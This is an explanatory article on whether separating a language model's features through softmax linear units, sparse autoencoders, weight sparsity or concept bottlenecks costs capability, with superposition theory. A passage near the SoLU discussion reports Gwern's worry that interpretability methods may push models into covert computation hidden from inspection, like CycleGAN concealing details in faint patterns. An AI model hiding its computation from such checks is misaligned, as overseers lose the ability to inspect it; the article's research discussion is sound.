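# Does separating a language model's features cost it capability? Sparse autoencoders, sparse models and concept bottlenecks

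## What it means to separate features, and how the cost is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the preceding ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how it makes these predictions by examining the numbers inside it. A main obstacle is that a single internal unit usually takes part in many unrelated jobs. Since 2022, several groups have tried to give each unit one job, either by analysing a finished model with an auxiliary network or by training the model under a constraint that forces this. Separating the jobs can make the model worse at predicting text. Published estimates of the damage range from a 100- to 1,000-fold rise in training compute to a small fixed offset, partly because researchers measured different things and used different baselines.

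### Inside the model

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts read the current vector and add their output to it. The resulting running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and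 they determine how strongly one part of the network acts on another.

Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that turns negative values into zero) and writes a fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to the result. Barez and colleagues give the easy case of a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and almost never elsewhere. Changing its activation pushes the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. "Blue" is then a feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, and the neuron is monosemantic.

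Most neurons in ordinary models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse one with 8,192. One neuron in the smaller network responded to four patterns: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". The neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of the four caused it. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each direction is a particular mix of neurons, so a model can represent a feature without giving it its own neuron.

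Disentanglement is the degree to which separate units or directions carry separate features.

### Two routes, and where the constraint sits

Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model's activations without changing the model. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Built-in methods constrain the model while it trains. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether the readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The parts of an SAE in ordinary use do not, since the model runs just as well without it. The SAE therefore has no effect on the model's capability until someone substitutes its reconstruction for the original activations, whereas a built-in constraint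 is always in force.

Designs differ in where they constrain activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' design, each MLP keeps its 8 largest neuron activations out of 8,192 on every token and sets the rest to zero. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, apply the constraint just before the MLP, so the MLP receives only the information carried by a few active features. Neither design changes attention.

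Sparsity can also be imposed on a model's weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which, at the extreme, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places. They also limited nonzero activations to one in four, so this is not quite a pure test of weight sparsity. According to the forum comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the attraction of sparse weights is certainty that the interactions between units are sparse.

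A concept bottleneck restricts a single layer before the output, so that the prediction has to pass through a list of named concepts. In the classic version, people choose these concepts in advance. Barez and colleagues call this a semantic constraint, as opposed to the structural constraint of sparsity, and note that accuracy drops when the list leaves out something relevant. Many designs therefore add a residual channel, a path around the bottleneck for information the concepts miss. This channel recovers accuracy but also lets unreadable information reach the output.

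### Scoring disentanglement

The most common score is based on automated descriptions of neurons. Korznikov and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the passages on which each of 100 random neurons fired most strongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new passages made the neuron fire (ten did and ten did not). The score is the average fraction of passages it classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, and the sparse model's neurons scored 0.866.

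With 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer, the average neuron is silent on more than 99.9 per cent of tokens, so a classifier that always answered "silent" would look almost perfect on running text. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that plain accuracy is misleading for this reason. Testing on equal numbers of active and silent passages avoids this problem but hides how many false positives a description would produce on running text. If a description is right 87 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage, the neuron would be active on fewer than one in a hundred of the tokens it picked out in running text, because silent tokens outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one. A high score on the balanced test therefore shows that the description captures something about the neuron, but not that it reliably identifies when the neuron fires.

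*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. Roughly 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed a test on held-out text, compared with about 1 per cent in an ordinary model.

Sparse probing works in the opposite direction, starting from a known property, such as a word's part of speech, and training a simple classifier to detect it from a few units. If the classifier succeeds, the feature is represented in those few units, but they may be polysemantic, meaning that they also represent other features.

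A circuit is the small set of units and connections that suffices for one behaviour, so its size measures how much of the network that behaviour needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for the smallest set of units that still reached a target loss, freezing every other unit at its average activation, and counted the remaining connections. One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark. In the sparse model, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type forward. This circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with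 comparable loss.

The authors call circuit size only a proxy, and it depends on the method used to switch off the rest of the network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication, found that setting unused units to zero instead of their average usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. A small circuit can also be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, and Korznikov and colleagues test for both. In a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons alone kept 95 per cent of the probability of "eat", and removing them cut it to a fifth. In a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons alone kept 96 per cent of the probability, but removing them still left about 90 per cent because the model had other ways to reach the same prediction.

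Intervention tests check whether changing a unit changes behaviour as its label predicts. Mack and colleagues edited features one at a time until the model switched its answer, such as from one pronoun to another, and compared how many edits different feature sets required. The features built into their model needed fewer edits than SAE features on all three tasks they tried. The same model beat SAEs on sparse probing but lost to them on automated description, so which method comes out ahead can depend on the score. Mack and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs with randomised parts matched fully trained ones on description, probing and even causal editing. Gao, Meng and colleagues find no widely accepted metric, and caution that sparse units may remain polysemantic. A claim that a design gained interpretability at some loss of capability therefore needs evidence for both the gain and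 the loss.

### Four ways to quote the cost

Training lowers the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, in units called nats, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

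**Extra loss at equal size and data** is the most direct measure. The constrained model's loss minus the ordinary model's is the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities, so an extra 0.03 nats means about 3 per cent higher perplexity whatever the starting point. For an SAE, the equivalent is the rise in spliced loss, which is the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* uses this as its main performance measure. Losses in nats on different texts are not comparable. For example, the Sparse Transformer's loss of 1.466 on simple children's stories does not show that it is a better model than one with a loss of 2.8 on web pages.

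One measure is how many times more training tokens the constrained model needs to match an ordinary model's loss. Mack and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the same configuration reached about the same loss with 3 billion, a ratio of 6.7. At 205 million parameters, the ratio was 9.4.

**Extra compute to equal loss.** Each token may also take longer to process. In the same experiments, each training token took 1.22 times as long in the large model and 1.47 times as long in the matching small one. Multiplying these by the increase in training tokens gives 8.2 and 13.8. These are close to the ends of the 8- to 14-fold range in the paper's introduction, although the introduction applies the whole range to the larger scale. The multiples measure machine time on particular chips, and counting arithmetic operations could give different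 results. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to use.

The general tool is the compute multiplier, which researchers developed to measure progress in algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) takes the ratio of two compute budgets that reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) make this ratio a function of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If method A reaches some performance with compute C, and method B reaches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is B's advantage at that scale. This advantage can change with scale. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, they found a gap of 7.9 times at one loss threshold and 29 times at a lower one. A multiplier for an interpretable design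 measured on small models may also grow or shrink on large ones.

**Benchmark points.** These are closest to what users care about and the hardest to convert into compute. One of the large models of Mack and colleagues had a loss of 2.842, against 2.828 for the ordinary model it was compared with. It scored 2.9 points lower on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, and 0.6 points higher on HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely continuation. The same small difference in loss can therefore look like a clear deficit or a slight gain, depending on the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) converts benchmark results into compute by pairing an improved model with a larger model that lacks the improvement. The difference in their training compute gives an estimate of what the improvement is worth, which still depends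 on the benchmark used.

### Converting between them

Over a wide range, loss falls roughly as a power of compute: L = kC^(−a), where k is a constant and a is a small positive number. Suppose an ordinary model reaches loss L₀ and a constrained model with the same compute reaches a higher loss L₁. If both improve at the same rate a, the constrained model needs

compute multiplier = (L₁ / L₀)^(1/a)

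times as much compute to catch up. Because a is small, 1/a is large, and modest differences in loss become big differences in compute. Take a = 0.06 for illustration, and an ordinary model with a loss of 3.0 nats:

| Loss above the ordinary model | Extra nats | Rise in perplexity | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 3% | 1.18 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 16% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 35% | 4.9 |

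An author can correctly describe the same result as a 5 per cent penalty or as more than a doubling of the training cost.

The conversion also shows how much compute a small mismatch in loss represents. Mack and colleagues matched their models' losses to within 1 per cent. At the large scale, the ordinary model finished slightly worse than the constrained one (2.828 against 2.808), so the ratio of 6.7 is somewhat too high. At the small scale, it finished slightly better (3.135 against 3.158), so 9.4 is somewhat too low. With a = 0.06, each mismatch is equivalent to very roughly 13 per cent of compute. That is small beside a factor of seven or nine, but it would obscure a claimed overhead of 10 per cent.

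Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute will bring the loss to zero. A more realistic formula therefore includes a floor, the irreducible loss E, and the multiplier becomes ((L₁ − E) / (L₀ − E))^(1/a). Gundlach and colleagues use E = 1.9 for their data. Adding the floor also means refitting a, because the curve then needs a larger exponent to pass through the same points. With E = 1.9 and an exponent of about 0.164, which gives the same slope at a loss of 3.0, the multipliers in the table hardly change, at 1.18, 2.2 and 4.4. Subtracting the floor but keeping the old exponent of 0.06 would wrongly turn the last one into 56. The floor matters more for better models, because their loss is closer to it. At a loss of 2.2, the same 1 per cent difference in loss corresponds to about 1.5 times the compute instead of 1.18.

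Some papers measure the cost as a change in the exponent itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a concept module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed offset. With a fixed offset in the exponent, the compute multiplier changes with scale. For example, if a design lowered a from 0.060 to 0.059, its compute multiplier would grow by about 12 per cent with every thousandfold increase in the ordinary model's compute.

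### The choice of baseline

All these figures compare a constrained model with an ordinary one. Researchers can choose an ordinary model with the same width, number of parameters, training compute or loss.

How the Sparse Transformer compares with an ordinary model depends on the ordinary model's width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on the same data, varying the number of neurons per layer and the number allowed to fire. Loss fell as either number rose, so a sparse model with 8,192 neurons per layer, 8 of them active, has a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same width. It matches the loss of an ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer, but has eight times as many MLP weights. It must also compute all 8,192 activations before it can pick the top 8, and in a straightforward implementation that step alone takes about four times the arithmetic of the smaller model's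 entire MLP.

The measured benefit also depends on the baseline. The sparse model's description score is 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the ordinary model of equal loss and 0.667 for the one of equal width. The paper's headline gain of 43 per cent is over the equal-loss model; the gain over the equal-width model is 30 per cent. If scores are measured from the guessing level of 0.5, the sparse model's score is about 3.5 times the equal-loss model's and 2.2 times the equal-width model's. Comparing models of equal loss is still the better test of interpretability, because a model that predicts less well may be easier to read only because it has learned less.

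Comparing models with equal numbers of parameters is ambiguous when most of the parameters are zero, because the count can include or exclude the zeros. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size lowers capability and raises interpretability. But when Gao, Rajaram and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and increased the model's total size, both improved. Someone who counts only nonzero weights could therefore conclude that extra sparsity doesn't reduce capability, or even increases it, although these models need hundreds of times the compute of ordinary ones.

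Comparing models at equal loss can also mislead, because the baseline may have used more compute than it needed to reach that loss. The large baseline of Mack and colleagues had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens, a little over two tokens per parameter. The usual rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is about twenty. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute, and the ParityTransformer's multiplier would be higher than eight when measured against that model.

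## 2022: softmax linear units, the first test in language models

Before 2022, the debate over whether readable models must perform worse drew on models other than language models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. One of its examples was a three-rule model that used only age and past crimes but predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. Rudin argued that a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, so at least one of them is probably simple. This argument works best for tables whose columns already mean something, whereas a language model has to construct its own features from raw text.

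Work on image autoencoders suggested the opposite. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied a penalty on the code by a factor β. With β above 1, single units of the code tended to track single properties, such as an object's position or size, but the rebuilt images could lose fine detail. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, attributed this loss to the penalty, which makes the code's units more independent but also reduces how much information the code holds about the image. Instead of raising β, they added a separate penalty on dependence between units. On simple two-dimensional shapes, their method scored about 0.82 for disentanglement, against 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. Part of the loss of detail had therefore come from β-VAE's penalty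 and not from disentanglement itself.

### How the softmax linear unit works

In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Softmax Linear Units*, which examined the question in language models. They suspected that superposition made neurons polysemantic, an idea Anthropic developed further in *Toy Models of Superposition* later that year. They looked for a change to the MLP that would discourage a model from spreading one feature over many neurons.

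They changed the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns each neuron's weighted sum x into its activation. Many transformers use a function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces it with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

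The softmax fractions add up to one across the layer, so one neuron's fraction can grow only if the total for the other neurons shrinks.

In a layer of eight neurons, one feature might drive a single neuron to 4 and leave the other seven at 0. SoLU turns the 4 into about 3.5. Another feature might drive four neurons to 2 and leave the other four at 0, which gives a vector of the same length. SoLU turns each 2 into about 0.44, so the vector's length drops from 4 to about 0.9. GeLU would have left both vectors almost unchanged. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron.

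### The performance cost, and its disappearance

In preliminary experiments, models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. If the same proportion holds in reverse, a SoLU model would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary one. Training it would take roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much compute with a fixed amount of text, or roughly 2 to 4 times as much if the text grew in proportion to the parameters.

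Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which removed the penalty. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. They trained matching pairs of SoLU and ordinary models from about 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, with each size roughly four times the one before. Every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the 50-billion-parameter model performed like one 1.01 times its size. In most cases the losses, which were between 1.6 and 3 nats, differed by about 0.01 nats. They thought all these differences were more likely than not to be noise.

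Benchmark results were also similar overall. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The softmax slowed training by less than 1 per cent. The team reused the training settings of its ordinary models without tuning them for SoLU, which if anything put SoLU at a disadvantage.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate how much SoLU reduces capability. The ordinary models it was compared with did not have the extra LayerNorm, which might have improved them too.

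### What the human raters found

To measure interpretability, three of the paper's authors rated neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, the rater had one to two minutes to read about 20 passages on which it fired strongly. The rater counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

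SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent in the models with up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be due to chance. The authors didn't know why the gain had shrunk. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that SoLU's effect may weaken in deep models. At the largest size, they had good evidence that SoLU with LayerNorm didn't reduce performance, but little evidence that it made neurons easier to interpret.

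They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so the LayerNorm may account for some of the improvement.

Closer checks support the interpretations of some neurons. In a one-layer model, each MLP neuron affects the output directly, so researchers can compare what makes it fire with how it changes the output. One neuron in the one-layer SoLU model fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. As expected, its output weights raise the probability of random mixed-case strings and lower that of common English words. In the early layers of larger SoLU models, the authors found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They had made almost no progress in understanding such neurons in ordinary models.

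The overall percentages are weaker evidence. The authors later added a warning to the paper that the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly show only what it responds to at high activation. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs that, like SoLU, push strong activations towards a single meaning. The test therefore probably made SoLU's neurons look more interpretable than they are.

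### Features hidden at small amplitude

The LayerNorm may have restored performance by undoing part of what SoLU does. LayerNorm brings every layer to the same overall scale, however weak its input. In the eight-neuron example, SoLU leaves the spread-out feature about four times weaker than the concentrated one. After LayerNorm, the spread-out feature has four neurons at 1 and four at −1, while the concentrated feature has one neuron at 2.6 and seven at about −0.4. The two vectors are equally long again. The same thing shows up in the algebra. The softmax denominator is the same number for every neuron in the layer, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it:

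LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · exp(x))

Some of the pressure to represent features in single neurons remains, because x · exp(x) grows much faster than x: it maps 2 to 15 and 4 to 218. When a feature concentrated in one neuron and a feature spread across several occur on the same token, the concentrated one therefore dominates. When no neuron fires strongly, LayerNorm amplifies the weak activations.

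Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that their models had two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons would dominate whenever they were present, and features spread over many neurons would take effect only on tokens where those were absent. The raters had looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out features are faint, but the rest of the model uses the activations after it.

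One author tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. We would expect this if LayerNorm lets spread-out features back in, but the check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the author knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which came from after.

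The authors also considered the recovery in performance circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and came back when LayerNorm could restore them. But LayerNorm may also have helped by correcting the scale of the activations and making training easier, and they had originally added it in the hope that it would. They attribute only "at least part" of the recovery to hidden features, and the loss curves can't separate the two explanations.

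A better test would be to silence every neuron whose activation before the LayerNorm was small and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise would mean the model depends on these small activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a recent model without SoLU in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

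### Should interpretability cost performance?

The LessWrong post *Interpretability isn’t Free*, a response to the SoLU paper, argues that making a network more interpretable should reduce its performance if its size and architecture are fixed. Training puts a network under heavy pressure to use every neuron. If superposition is real, the trained network benefits from having more concepts than neurons, so it can't give each neuron a single meaning without losing some of those concepts. Giving every concept its own neuron could preserve performance, but the network would have to grow, possibly exponentially, since the original network could in principle use each combination of active neurons for a different concept. The larger network would still face the same problem, because there is always a finer distinction worth representing. The post's author presents this as an intuitive model and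 is not confident in the conclusion.

SoLU without the LayerNorm fits the argument, since neurons became more readable and performance fell. SoLU with the LayerNorm is compatible with the argument but does little to confirm it. Its neurons were more readable at the same size and loss, but the post's claim is about perfect interpretability, which these models did not reach. Even by a generous test, about 40 per cent of neurons in the smaller SoLU models had no clear meaning, and the models may have carried further features at low amplitude.

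The argument also doesn't establish how much capability a constrained model would lose. The post says that each further refinement of a concept lowers the model's loss by only a tiny amount. If a constrained model gives neurons to its most useful features and drops the least useful ones, it could lose little capability, depending on the combined value of the dropped features. Training produced polysemantic neurons, but that does not prove they were necessary. Rudin's point about many models with similar accuracy applies here too, since an equally good network with readable neurons might exist without ordinary training ever finding it. The premise that superposition causes polysemantic neurons is also disputed, most recently in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

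A reply to the post suggests why interpretability might not reduce performance. Modules with clear interfaces could make the parts of a model easier to coordinate and help training escape poor solutions. If so, separating features might even improve performance. The SoLU models show no sign of this, as none performed better than an ordinary model 1.05 times its size.

The post quotes a different worry about SoLU from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asked whether every interpretability method creates an incentive for covert computation, in which a model looks simple but does its real work where the method can't detect it. Gwern compared this to CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one style to another and back, such as aerial photographs into maps. Because its training rewarded it for recovering the original photograph, it learned to hide the necessary details in the map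 as a pattern too faint for people to see. Gwern thought a model that only appeared interpretable would be more dangerous than one that was plainly opaque. Researchers could unintentionally make this worse by keeping the methods that seem to produce readable models at no loss of performance, since some of those methods may just be too weak to detect the hidden computation.

The SoLU results support a mild version of this worry. The features most likely to have escaped the raters were in the small activations, and a researcher who looked only at the output of the SoLU could easily have concluded that the readable neurons carried all the information. Elhage and colleagues raised this danger themselves. It did not require anything like deception, because the training objective rewarded only good predictions, and any path that let useful information through would have lowered the loss. Anyone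 can also inspect that information in the activations after the LayerNorm. The SoLU experiments provide no evidence for or against Gwern's stronger suggestion that interpretability methods might produce models with a hidden optimisation process of their own.

The worry also applies outside the MLP, because SoLU changes neither attention nor the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues expected more superposition in the residual stream than in MLP neurons, since no nonlinear function there favours individual units. A model could therefore have readable MLP neurons while its features still overlap in the residual stream.

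## Theory from 2022 on: why separating features might cost capability

The experiments with softmax linear units left open whether a model has to share neurons between features to perform well. That is hard to test in a real language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Since 2022, researchers have therefore studied small networks trained on artificial data, where they choose the features. Their work suggests two reasons why separating features might reduce capability. A model may have too few dimensions to represent every useful feature separately. It may also be able to compute more functions of its features when the computations overlap.

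### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked when a network gives its features overlapping directions. Their toy network receives a vector x with one entry per feature, compresses it into fewer dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by its transpose, Wᵀ, reads each feature back along its own direction. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance, which stands for how much the feature would improve a real model's predictions. The other setting is sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input.

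The smallest interesting case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network can give them opposite directions by storing the single number x₁ − x₂. With no bias, the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Active features | Probability | Stored number | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
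| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The shared arrangement fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so its expected error is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature exactly and always guesses the average value, p, for the second, the expected error is p(1 − p). Sharing is better when 2p² is less than p(1 − p), or when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, sharing has an error of 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for storing one feature. Giving the shared arrangement a bias as well would lower its error, so sharing would also be better at some values of p above 1/3.

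Sharing a dimension depends on the ReLU. Without it, the second output would be −1 whenever only the first feature was active, and the network would make an error every time either feature appeared alone. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

If one feature is much more important than the other, the network does better to give it the whole dimension and avoid interference. In the two-feature example with p = 0.05, sharing is best as long as neither feature is more than 18 times as important as the other. At p = 0.2, the limit falls to 3 times.

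Larger toy networks behave similarly. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when all the features were always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. The changes between these arrangements were abrupt, which Elhage and colleagues found encouraging because it suggests that superposition can disappear completely under the right conditions.

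In these toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations is enough to remove superposition, but it raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a language model with a fixed number of neurons to perform much worse without superposition. Language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Features this rare are almost never active at the same time, so a model can represent many of them with the same neurons.

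### A limited budget of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that training divides among features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Each of the two opposite features in the example has a capacity of 1/2. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions.

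When the loss is at its minimum, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares a dimension would lower the loss by the same amount. The most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of a dimension given to a feature lowers the loss more than the second half.

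Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly when features share dimensions in a small network whose neurons square their inputs. Sharing there depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, extreme values. If the kurtosis is at or below 3, the value for a normal distribution, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. An on-off feature that is active 5 per cent of the time has a kurtosis of about 18. Features like this share dimensions if their importance is between about 12 and 100 per cent of the level at which a feature gets a full dimension.

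A designer who forbids features from sharing dimensions must therefore either drop some of the features in this middle band or add dimensions. In the two-feature example, dropping one feature raises the error from 0.005 to 0.0475, while adding a second dimension lowers it to zero. The effect on a language model depends on how many features fall in the band and how much they contribute in total, neither of which the theory specifies.

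Scherlis and colleagues also point out that neurons can be polysemantic without any shortage of dimensions. Two features can have perpendicular directions that are rotated away from the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. The model then has enough dimensions to separate them, so the capacity argument gives no reason to expect a loss of capability.

### Computing with overlapping features

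Rebuilding an input takes very little computation, so *Toy Models of Superposition* included a second task, outputting the absolute value of each feature. One feature needs two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. Elhage and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network on 100 features. Each neuron was used for a single feature when every feature was always active, but for many features when each was active on only one input in a thousand.

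Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of computation in superposition in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. Their main task is to determine, for every pair among m on-off features, whether both are active. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and outputs 1 only when both features are active. Each neuron then has a single meaning, but 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons.

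The overlapping method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both features are active. Other features may make some of these neurons fire, but if few features are active at once, this happens rarely and has little effect on the average. The number of neurons needed for one such layer grows only as the square root of m, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the input features already overlap.

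Small errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that correct them. They prove that a deep network of width d can then imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5 in which every unit is a separate feature. If d is 1,000, the circuit's width is roughly 32,000.

The logarithmic factors make these results hard to apply to a model of any particular size. When the input features don't overlap, the width in the proof is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the allowed error. With natural logarithms and a constant of one, (log m)⁸ alone is about 5 million for m = 1,000 features, ten times the width of the obvious method. A tighter proof might need far fewer neurons. The theorem shows that overlapping needs fewer neurons than the obvious method once there are enough features, but it doesn't give the number of features required.

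In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument to prove a minimum number of neurons that a network needs even when its features overlap. For example, there are 1,000! ways to reorder 1,000 features, so a network whose weights can be set to perform any of these reorderings needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500, bits of weights. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 1,070 weights, or a square matrix at least 33 neurons wide. In general, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that need only about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight.

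Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing with them. On the order of log m′ neurons can be enough to store m′ features in nearly perpendicular directions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that this leaves an exponential gap between the number of features a layer can store and the number of computations it can perform. A model could therefore have plenty of room to store its features and still need its computations to overlap.

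The all-pairs result of Hänni and colleagues is consistent with this bound, even though it produces about m²/2 answers with roughly √m neurons. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs matter. That selection happens later, when the answers are read out. Adler and Shavit count the weights needed to select particular pairs and output the results in a given order.

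### How wide would an unmixed network have to be?

The lower bound implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ignoring constants, a layer of 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features, so a network with one neuron per feature would have to be 100 times as wide. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, it would have to be about 750 times as wide. If language models worked close to this limit, the extra width needed to separate their features would grow with scale.

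How much extra computation a wider layer needs depends on how the hardware handles zeros. Suppose an overlapping layer of 1,000 neurons computed 100,000 pairs from 100,000 input features in the pairs task. Each of its square weight matrices would hold a million weights. A layer with a separate neuron for each pair would have only 200,000 nonzero weights, because each neuron reads two inputs, but its full weight matrix would have 10 billion entries. On hardware that multiplies every zero, the separated layer would need about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as the overlapping one. On ideal hardware that skipped zeros with no overhead, it might need less.

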